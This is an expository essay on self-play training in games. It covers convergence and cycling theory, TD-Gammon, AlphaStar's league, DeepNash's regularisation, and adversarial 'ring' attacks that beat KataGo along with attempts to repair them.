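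Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the result, and at best it reduces the number of nodes in a game tree to its square root. A game tree counts a position once for each route that leads to it. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of the chess tree at 10¹²⁸, so even at best pruning leaves 10⁶⁴ nodes.

Two accounts of self-play in these games seem to contradict each other. Murphy (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning*, without proof or reference, that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information. Schmid gives a counterexample showing that players who repeatedly choose best responses to each other need not converge, even in such games.

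In the counterexample, player 1 chooses L or R. Player 2 then chooses a or b after L, and c or d after R. The counterexample works if player 1 gets 0 after a or c and 1 after b or d, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. Player 2 should answer L with a and R with c, which leaves player 1 with 0.

But suppose player 1 is currently playing L. The policy "a after L, d after R" is then a best response, because player 1 never plays R and so the mistake of answering it with d doesn't affect the result. Player 1 switches to R and wins 1. Player 2 now needs to answer R with c, but can answer L with b, since L no longer occurs. Player 1 goes back to L, and the cycle begins again.

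Player 2's policy is exploitable by 1 throughout. The time average is also exploitable, because it responds correctly to L only half the time, so player 1 would win 0.5 per game against it by always playing L. With these payoffs, the cycle has two stages if the players update in turn and four if they update simultaneously, each responding to the other's previous policy.

Player 2 is forgetting, like the yeast that lost its immunity when no toxin was present. Each player can prevent this by choosing a response that is best from every position, including those the opponent currently avoids. Game theorists call such a response sub-game perfect. Player 2 then always answers with a and c. Player 1 may still switch between L and R, but either move earns 0, so every policy in the sequence is optimal.

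Schmid notes that the same condition is enough in any finite game of this kind. After one round of updates, the last decisions in the game are correct. After two rounds, so are the decisions before those, because they now lead to correct play. After as many rounds as the longest game has moves, both policies are optimal throughout, and self-play has carried out the backward calculation. Murphy's claim is true of a learner that does this, but not of every learner that keeps finding best responses.

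AlphaZero doesn't meet the condition. Its games reach only a tiny fraction of all positions, and one set of weights determines its play in all of them, so training on some positions can make its play worse in others. It has partial protection because its search examines replies that the opponent would not normally choose, and because it adds random noise to its move preferences so that games sometimes include unusual moves. A short search would find the right answers in the two-move game, but in chess the consequences of many mistakes appear only far beyond the reach of the search.

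### Programs with different blind spots

Byrnes argued that theory may not require AlphaZero to converge, because its network obviously can't hold enough information for perfect play. Imperfect programs can form a cycle even in a game that has a perfect policy. Suppose a game is a draw unless a player falls into one of three traps, and three programs have the following habits.

| Program | Trap it sets | Trap it falls into |
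|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A perfect program, which sets all three traps and falls into none, beats them all. If a learner has only enough capacity to represent these three programs and always trains to beat its latest version, it will cycle from A to C to B and back to A. With enough capacity to represent the perfect program, it could reach that program and stop changing.

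A learner limited to A, B and C is in effect playing rock-paper-scissors, and its best policy is an equal mixture of the three. Although the full game has an optimal policy without randomness, a game between limited programs may not. The theorem about perfect information therefore gives less assurance about a neural network than it seems to.

The limit is better described as one of computation and training than of information capacity. A short computer program can specify perfect chess, since it needs only the rules and instructions for backward calculation, but it would take far too long to run. A network has to choose each move with limited computation, and training has to find suitable weights. Nobody has proved that a network of AlphaZero's size couldn't play perfectly, but Byrnes's argument requires only that training doesn't find one that does. Attacks on later Go programs have confirmed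 that superhuman players can have serious blind spots.

### What the dice do in backgammon

Self-play produced a strong backgammon program long before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. The network estimated each side's chances of winning. After every move, training adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. This method is called temporal-difference learning.

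In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) argued that TD-Gammon's success owed less to temporal-difference learning than to backgammon itself and the way the two sides learned together. They tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with a much cruder procedure. Their network had about 4,000 weights, all starting at zero. At each step, the current champion played a challenger with slightly different weights, and the champion's weights changed if the challenger won. The procedure could not identify which moves had been good, and it tested challengers only against the current champion.

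"Surprisingly, this worked rather well," Pollack and Blair (1998) wrote in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, although one might expect such a learner to go in circles or get stuck. They explained the result by treating the learning process as a "meta-game", in which two learners can settle into a poor equilibrium. For example, they might draw every game, or keep playing the same kind of game and never reach the positions in which they are weak.

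Both of these outcomes are unlikely in backgammon, because it has no draws and the dice lead to new positions even if the players don't change how they play. Dice would also fix the problem in the two-move game above. If a roll sometimes forced player 1 to play R, answering with d would lower player 2's average payoff, so every best response would have to include c. Randomness in the rules can thus bring a learner closer to Schmid's condition of playing well everywhere.

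In a published comment, Tesauro (1998) objected that the simple learner was much weaker than his own 1992 networks. He showed this by testing those networks against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program. He suggested that the simple learner had learned only a linear approximation to good play. A linear evaluation adds up separate scores for the features of a position, so it can't account for how they interact. For instance, leaving a single piece exposed is much more dangerous if several enemy pieces are in range.

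The two positions are compatible. The dice may explain why even a crude learner made progress in backgammon, while the learning method explains why TD-Gammon improved much more. Chess and Go have no dice, so AlphaZero has to get its variety from search and added noise.

### Cycles in the middle of the range

Another explanation is that cycles occur mostly among strategies of intermediate skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that this is true of chess, Go, StarCraft II and many other games that people play. If height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, such a game looks like a spinning top, narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top.

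In the strictest version of the idea, the strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles occur only within layers. From top to bottom, the layers get larger up to some point and then smaller. The trap game has this structure. Its top layer is the perfect program, and its middle layer is A, B and C. The bottom layer is a program that sets no traps and falls into all of them, so the sizes are 1, 3 and 1. Rock-paper-scissors has a single layer, so a learner has no higher layer to reach. Czarnecki and colleagues note that many textbook games don't have the spinning-top structure, and that results about those games may be a poor guide to the games people play.

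It makes sense that the middle is widest, because average players can have many different combinations of strengths and weaknesses, while there are fewer ways to play almost perfectly. There are also few ways to play as badly as possible, because losing reliably requires knowing which moves are worst.

Cycles may still be common, and Czarnecki and colleagues show that games with many moves contain extremely long ones. A learner can get past a wide layer if its training opponents include the whole layer. In the trap game, A, B and C each break even against an equal mixture of all three, and only the perfect program does better. Results against just one of the three don't single out the perfect program in this way.

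The hypothesis suggests why AlphaZero would meet fewer cycles once it was very strong, but not how it got through intermediate levels of skill while playing only its latest version. A plausible explanation is that search improved the network enough between versions for the next version to enter a higher layer and beat everything in the layer below, including opponents it had never played. The strength curves don't test this explanation.

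### Measuring cycles in chess

Most of the early evidence for the spinning-top structure came from artificial players, such as search programs that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same structure in human chess. They drew on more than a billion online games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month.

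They divided the players into rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. For every pair of bands, they calculated the average score over games with each side playing White. To measure cycles, they counted sets of three bands that beat one another in a circle. They also grouped the bands into clusters by finding a Nash equilibrium of the table of scores, putting the bands it used into one cluster, removing them and repeating with the rest. A purely transitive table gives clusters of one band each, while rock-paper-scissors gives a single cluster of three.

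By both measures, cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and became rarer further above or below that range. The pattern was similar on both websites and in every year from 2013 to 2020. Most players also have ratings in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they must learn to deal with so many different styles. But Lichess gives all new players a rating of 1500, which could more simply explain at least part of the overlap.

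The method may also make the ends of the rating range look more transitive than they are. If two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the score that the Elo formula predicts. Those scores are transitive by construction, and the missing pairings are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. In the middle of the range, each band averages over thousands of people, so a cycle between three styles of play that are all common at the same rating would not appear.

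Sanjaya and colleagues also simulated training with a fixed number of past opponents. They began with the weakest bands and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the group with one that beat the current group on average, choosing the weakest if several qualified. The process converged when the group had at least 50 members, and they concluded that large, diverse populations are "imperative" for training programs in games like chess. AlphaZero is evidence against such a strong conclusion. The simulation improves by the smallest step available each time, whereas a program that searches can take much larger steps.

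### An AlphaZero-style program in Chinese chess

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They found the spinning-top pattern in more than 10,000 human games, using much the same method as Sanjaya and colleagues. They also trained an AlphaZero-style program and had three of its successive versions play one another.

Black beat red with probability 0.62, red beat blue with 0.54, and blue beat black with 0.63. (The paper prints the last result as red beating black, but that contradicts the first result, and the cycle it describes requires blue to win.) If these figures hold up, training against the latest version produced a cycle in a game of perfect information, as Byrnes's argument allows.

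The evidence for this cycle is weak, though. Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points, so 0.54 is less than one standard error from an even score. If blue is in fact slightly better than red, the order is blue, black, red, and there is no cycle. Even a real cycle among three versions would not show that the program had stopped improving, since all three could lose to a later version.

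Li and colleagues then trained a second program, JiangJun, against a changing mixture of its past versions. After 726,000 training steps, it beat the AlphaZero-style program in 85% of games. To compare how exploitable the two programs were, they trained an attacker against each for about 150,000 steps. The attacker won 25.53% of its games against the AlphaZero-style program and 8.41% against JiangJun. From these figures, they conclude that JiangJun is closer to optimal play.

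The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. In a symmetric game, a best response must at least break even, because a player can always copy the opponent's strategy and score one half on average. An attacker that wins 25.53% of its games needs draws in about 49% to break even, and one that wins 8.41% needs draws in about 83%. With fewer draws, the attackers did worse than a copy of their target would have, so they were not close to best responses. The lower figure for JiangJun shows that it was harder for this kind of attacker to beat, but a stronger program would be harder to beat even if it had an equally serious blind spot. A more successful attacker could reveal such a blind spot, as researchers later found in Go.

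## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. By 2022 it was far stronger than the best human players, and its later networks were stronger than its earlier ones. It could be said to have converged on superhuman play, in the sense that it did better and better against past versions, rival programs and people. These opponents had all learned to play good Go, and one that learned only to beat KataGo might play quite differently.

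### Training against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues built such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They kept the strongest KataGo network of the time fixed and trained a much smaller network to beat it. Their method resembles AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The attacker learns only from its own moves, because it is meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

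An attacker that loses every game has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against early, weak KataGo networks. Each time it won more than half its games, they gave it a stronger opponent, first later networks and then the final network with increasing amounts of search.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in turn. Without search, KataGo often passed when it wrongly rated its position as won, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way, although its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

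A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. For most of that time, it could save the ring with moves that even a fairly new human player might find.

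*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, calls this program the "cyclic adversary". The name refers to the ring of stones on the board, not to any cycling in KataGo's training.

KataGo's strength depends on its visits, the number of simulations it runs before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is stronger than any human above 128 visits. Their attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions that it had gone on to lose but could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

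The attacker's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so the equilibrium value is 0. A win rate of 97.3% then means an exploitability of at least 0.946, close to the maximum of 1.

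### Amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games its search still used KataGo's network to predict human replies, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

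The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle. This is a problem for the strictest version of the spinning-top hypothesis, in which cycles occur only within layers, because it would put a superhuman program in the same layer as amateurs and a beginner-level attacker. The looser claim that cycles are less common among strong players could still be true, because one cycle doesn't show how common they are.

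The triangle also doesn't show that KataGo's training cycled, since KataGo never met the attacker during self-play.

### Three attempts at repair

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that occur in the attack. He later added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and tried two repairs of their own. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each repaired program. The last column gives the attacker's training computation as a percentage of the program's, including the computation used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

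| Repair | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
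| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
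| Different architecture | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu's repair worked well against attackers that were no longer being trained. After he added positions from two newer attacks in early 2024, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. Each time, though, further training produced an attacker that won again. The "gift" attack did not use a ring, but led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The rule against repeating a board position then prevented KataGo from making a recapture it needed.

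For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Over the nine rounds, the attackers needed about 18 times as much computation as the defence. To test the final program against unfamiliar attacks, the researchers also trained separate attackers that had never met the intermediate versions. These did well at 512 visits but won only 4% or 5% of games at 4,096.

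The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer to about the level of the best human players, but it had the same weakness. The attacker's additional training against the transformer took about 73% as much computation as training the transformer itself, although the attacker's training took more in total. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer in training, also won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

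An attacker that wins 42% of its games does worse than a copy of its target would, as did the attackers in Chinese chess, so its win rate alone does not show that exploitability is above zero. It does show a blind spot, because an attacker this weak in ordinary play should win almost no games. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against their attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

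No known report from 2025 or 2026 describes a defence that withstands new attackers. Tseng and colleagues mention a 2024 hybrid of the two architectures that was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, cites the original win rate of more than 97% and mentions no successful repair in its account of the attack. But Wu started releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, so it is unclear whether current versions are vulnerable.

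### An arms race between attacker and defender

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the attack, suggested that repeated repairs might go round in circles and just move the weakness about, "like squeezing a balloon". If the repairs cycled, fixing a new weakness would reopen an old one and earlier attackers would start winning again, whereas if the weakness only moved, they would keep losing while new attackers kept winning.

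Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every version of KataGo, as in a time-shift experiment. With at least 16 visits, each version typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The attackers did much better against older versions of KataGo than newer ones. This is the pattern of an arms race, so KataGo's weakness changed over the rounds but the process did not cycle.

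KataGo's training data probably helped to prevent cycling. The games from all previous rounds stayed in the data, which the researchers had not planned, so the program kept practising against old attacks. The attackers did not keep practising against old versions of KataGo, because each round pushed the previous round's games out of their data. They still beat those versions, probably because their new attacks also worked on them.

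An arms race can nevertheless reduce strength in ordinary play. Each new version had become better at resisting the attackers so far, but the program from the ninth round lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, with both at 4,096 visits. It lost fewer games to the ninth attacker with the same amount of search. The loss to KataGo completes a second triangle, in which the repaired program beats the original attacker, the original attacker beats the original KataGo, and the original KataGo beats the repaired program.

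### Why self-play did not find the attack

Since changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only faces opponents that play like it does may never encounter a large ring under attack, and so may never learn to evaluate one. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they trained an attacker starting from KataGo's own weights, so it began roughly where the next version in self-play would. It made no progress in 50 million training steps, whereas other attackers had clearly improved by then. They could not rule out later improvement, but the result suggests that small changes to KataGo don't easily lead to the attack.

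This failure would differ from forgetting, because KataGo may never have had the skill. An early KataGo network resisted one version of the attack better than later networks did, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its stones.

### What the attacks say about convergence

The attacks refute the claim that self-play had brought KataGo's exploitability close to zero, but not the claim that KataGo had improved against other programs and human players. The result would have been different, however, if the opponents had included the attacker. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger in ordinary play.

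An attack on a frozen network cannot show whether KataGo's last iterate would have settled, but the attacks do provide some evidence about the time average. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained against the final network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, though not against a very early one. A player who picked a network at random from the whole run for each game would therefore probably still lose more than half of their games to the attacker, so even if the average settled, it was probably not near an equilibrium.

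An attack on a frozen program is a much harsher test than ordinary play. The ring attacker trained on about a million games against a program that could not learn from its losses, and it could look up that program's preferred reply in any position. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some weakness, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program keep learning while under attack, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

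The harsh test was needed to discover the weakness, but once the attack was known, people could use it without special access. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other Go programs.

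A program can be highly exploitable without cycling, like the learner that stops at "always paper". If programs had repeatedly gained and lost the ability to handle rings during KataGo-style training, their results against a fixed ring attacker should have risen and fallen. Tseng and colleagues tracked these results for the transformer and for a convolutional network trained for comparison. In the transformer, the weakness appeared early and showed no sign of going away, apart from brief drops when the researchers switched to a larger, newly initialised network. This is evidence against cycling in that skill, although the programs could still have cycled in skills that the ring attackers did not test.

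## StarCraft II and Stratego: two ways to stop the cycling

Every position in Go has a best move, though no program can always find it. In StarCraft II and Stratego, players must often choose without knowing what the opponent has or is doing. StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies at the same time, and each sees only what their own units can see. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces are, but usually learn a piece's rank only when it fights.

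Hidden ranks in Stratego make bluffing possible, and bluffing easily leads to cycles. A player can chase an enemy piece with a weak piece as if it were a strong one. When bluffs are rare, the opponent should run away, so bluffing works. As bluffs become common, the opponent does better to fight, and bluffing stops working. Once bluffs are rare again, the opponent should run away again. This is much like matching pennies, where two learners circle the equilibrium if each follows its own gradient. Simultaneous choices can also cause cycles without hidden pieces, as in rock-paper-scissors.

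Calculating backward from the end of the game doesn't solve this problem. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the value of a move under hidden information also depends on how the players behaved earlier, and on how they would have behaved with other pieces. For example, whether to run from an advancing piece depends on how often the opponent advances weak ones. In Texas hold'em poker, a program can consider all 1,326 hands an opponent might hold, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, which is too many to consider individually.

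Researchers have used two main remedies for the cycling. One keeps old opponents in training, so that a policy must cope with past versions of its opponents as well as the latest ones. The other pulls each update towards a reference policy, which damps the cycling.

### Responding to the whole past

The oldest version of the first remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the rule as

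πₖ₊₁ = k/(k + 1) · πₖ + 1/(k + 1) · BR,

where πₖ is a player's average policy after k moves and BR is the best response to the opponent's average.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move. The table shows the next three rounds.

| Round | Move | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
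|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |

In round 2, paper scores 0.5 against an even mixture of rock and paper, while scissors scores 0 and rock −0.5, so both players choose paper again. In round 3, paper and scissors tie at 1/3 against the average, and the players switch to scissors. If they always break ties in favour of the new move, the exploitability of the average after n moves is exactly 1/n, or 0.01 after 100. The moves themselves keep cycling, soon in runs of three scissors, three rocks and three papers, and each move on its own is still as exploitable as at the start.

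Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this can fail when the game isn't zero-sum. In a version of his game, each player has three moves, numbered 1 to 3 and arranged in a ring. The first player scores 1 for matching the second, the second player scores 1 for being one step ahead of the first, and otherwise they score 0. If both start at 1, the second player moves on to 2, the first follows, the second moves on to 3, and so on. A player switches only once the opponent's new move is more common than the old one in the whole record, so the stages get longer, each eventually lasting about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each stage therefore makes up about a third of all play by the time it ends, which is enough to keep the averages cycling instead of converging.

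Even in zero-sum games, fictitious play relies on time averages, which are hard to form with neural networks. Neural fictitious self-play works around this by training one network to respond to past play and a second to imitate the average of those responses. The first network's best responses are only approximate. Karthikeyan and Pant use a generalised version of fictitious play that allows approximate best responses, provided the errors shrink to zero.

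### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, described by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted fictitious play to a much larger game. Its networks first learned to imitate human games, which was enough to put them above 84% of ranked players. They then trained in a "league" of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The league had twelve learning agents of three kinds:

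- The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played both past and current opponents. They met past opponents in proportion to how often those opponents beat them. An opponent that won 60% of its games would therefore come up six times as often as one that won 10%.
- The three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
- The six league exploiters played against all past players and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

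The exploiters resemble the attackers that researchers trained against KataGo, except that the main agents kept learning and could train against the exploiters. At intervals, the exploiters could be reset to the network that imitated humans, which made them more likely to find different attacks. The league eventually contained almost 900 distinct players.

Vinyals and colleagues tested ways of choosing opponents in smaller experiments with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured strength by Elo rating against a set of test agents, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

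| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by how often they win | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was much stronger than either method that used only past opponents, and it was rated just 21 points below the mixture. The Elo formula predicts that the mixture would score 53% in a direct match. But the self-play agent won less than half its games against its most difficult predecessor, which is a sign of forgetting, and possibly of cycling, that the rating hardly reflects. Agents trained with the other two methods forgot less but learned slowly, probably because many of their games were against opponents they could learn little more from.

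Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, assuming the best mixture of players from each. By this measure, performance rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

In the full run, the AlphaStar team repeatedly computed a Nash equilibrium of the table of results among all the players so far during training. Most of the weight in the equilibrium mixture went to recent players. Old players would have stayed in the mixture if they had kept beating new ones. One player entered on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when it was dominated by newer ones. This is good evidence that the league did not return to its old strategies, but it can't reveal weaknesses that no league player exploited.

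The final agents played anonymously on the official StarCraft II server and reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games did not test whether a human could learn to exploit AlphaStar over repeated play.

### Other ways of using old opponents

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, used a simpler mixture. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Every ten iterations, a copy of the current agent joined the pool of past versions, with a quality score equal to the highest in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell and it became a less likely opponent. The researchers also used the scores to measure progress. When the agent was improving quickly, older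 versions soon had very low scores, and when improvement slowed, the agent played a wider range of past versions.

Policy-space response oracles are methods that choose the mixture by solving a smaller game. The learner keeps a collection of policies, plays them against one another and finds a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with only rock adds paper. The equilibrium of those two is to always play paper, so the learner adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, and the search ends because no response gains anything against that mixture. Large games are much harder. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, warn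 that the number of policies needed may grow exponentially with the number of states in the game. Karthikeyan and Pant add that with a limited training budget, the collection fills up with under-trained policies.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play methods by two rules, one for which policies to store and one for which stored policies to use as opponents. In a simple test environment, policies changed in cycles under various methods of this kind. A pool of old opponents is therefore not enough to prevent cycling. It also matters which opponents the learner meets and how well it learns to respond to them.

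### Pulling the policy towards a reference

AlphaStar also used a form of the second remedy. Its training penalised agents for moving away from the policy that imitated humans. In the smaller experiments, this penalty raised the rating from 1,020 to 1,400, a larger gain than the exploiters produced. Vinyals and colleagues used the penalty mainly to keep agents playing a wide range of human strategies, so the gain doesn't show that it reduced cycling.

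For DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, damping the cycles was the main purpose. Perolat and colleagues used a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, which repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty of η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) for making move a, where π is the player's policy, π_ref is the reference policy and η sets the strength of the pull. The opponent receives the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.
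2. Let both players learn by the replicator equation until they settle.
3. Make the policies they have reached the new references, and start again.

With η = 0.2, a player who makes a move twice as often as the reference does loses 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14 each time they make it. A player who makes it less often than the reference gets a bonus.

Matching pennies shows how this stops the cycling. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of showing heads, and let u = log(p/(1 − p)) and v = log(q/(1 − q)), which are both 0 at equilibrium. If the reference is to show heads half the time, then near the equilibrium u changes at a rate of v − ηu, and v at a rate of −u − ηv. The terms v and −u rotate the players' strategies around the equilibrium, while the terms in η pull them towards it. With η = 0.2, each full turn reduces the distance from the equilibrium to about 28% of its previous value.

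A poor reference still stops the cycling, but it can do so far from the equilibrium, where each player shows heads 50% of the time. Perolat and colleagues give an example with η = 0.2 in which both references show heads 99.9% of the time. The first player settles at 89.6% heads and the second at 26.3%. Resetting the references corrects this quickly. One can calculate that the second round ends at about 47% and 39%, and the third at about 48% and 50%. A larger η makes each round settle faster but leaves its result closer to the old reference, so more rounds may be needed.

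Earlier theoretical work proved that both parts of the method converge in games small enough to treat exactly. Within each round, a measure of the distance to the resting point falls at least as fast as e^(−ηt), and from round to round, the resting points approach an equilibrium of the original game. Because the current policy itself converges, there is no need to average networks or store hundreds of old ones.

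DeepNash replaced the exact policies with a neural network and ended each round after a fixed number of training steps, whether or not learning had settled. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, but that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable. The main evidence for convergence is therefore its results against other players. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and placed third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs.

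Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result was weaker than it looked. Most strong players had left the site by then, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DeepNash as third among "all professional Gravon Stratego players", which makes the ranking sound more impressive than it was.

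### Fixed, reset and running-average references

A fixed reference is the simplest choice, but it pulls the policy away from equilibrium unless the reference is itself an equilibrium or the pull fades during training. R-NaD removes this bias by periodically resetting the reference. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a June preprint by an independent researcher, instead uses a running average of the learner's own past policies as the reference. In small games, each step combines an optimistic gradient update with a small move towards this average. At an equilibrium, the policy and its average coincide, so the pull disappears.

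Savcı compared the three over 5,000 training steps without weakening the pull. A fixed reference of equal probabilities worked perfectly in rock-paper-scissors, where it is the equilibrium. In a random game with ten moves for each player, the final policies had an exploitability of 0.12 with the fixed reference, 0.09 with periodic resets and 0.003 with the running average, compared with 2.5 for plain self-play. These results used default settings, and Savcı reports that the running average and the periodic resets tie when both are well tuned.

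The main claimed advantage of a running average is that it is easier to tune. If the reference falls too far behind, it pulls the policy back towards outdated play and can make it highly exploitable. A reference reset every 200 steps is about 100 steps old on average, but almost 200 just before each reset. A running average that gives 1% weight to the newest policy always lags by about 100 steps. In the Coin Game, a small two-player game, training failed in 10 of 40 runs with resets every 200 steps and in none with this running average. But no runs failed with resets every 100 steps either. Over all the settings tested, the failure rates were 32% with resets and 25% with a running average, a difference that could be due to chance.

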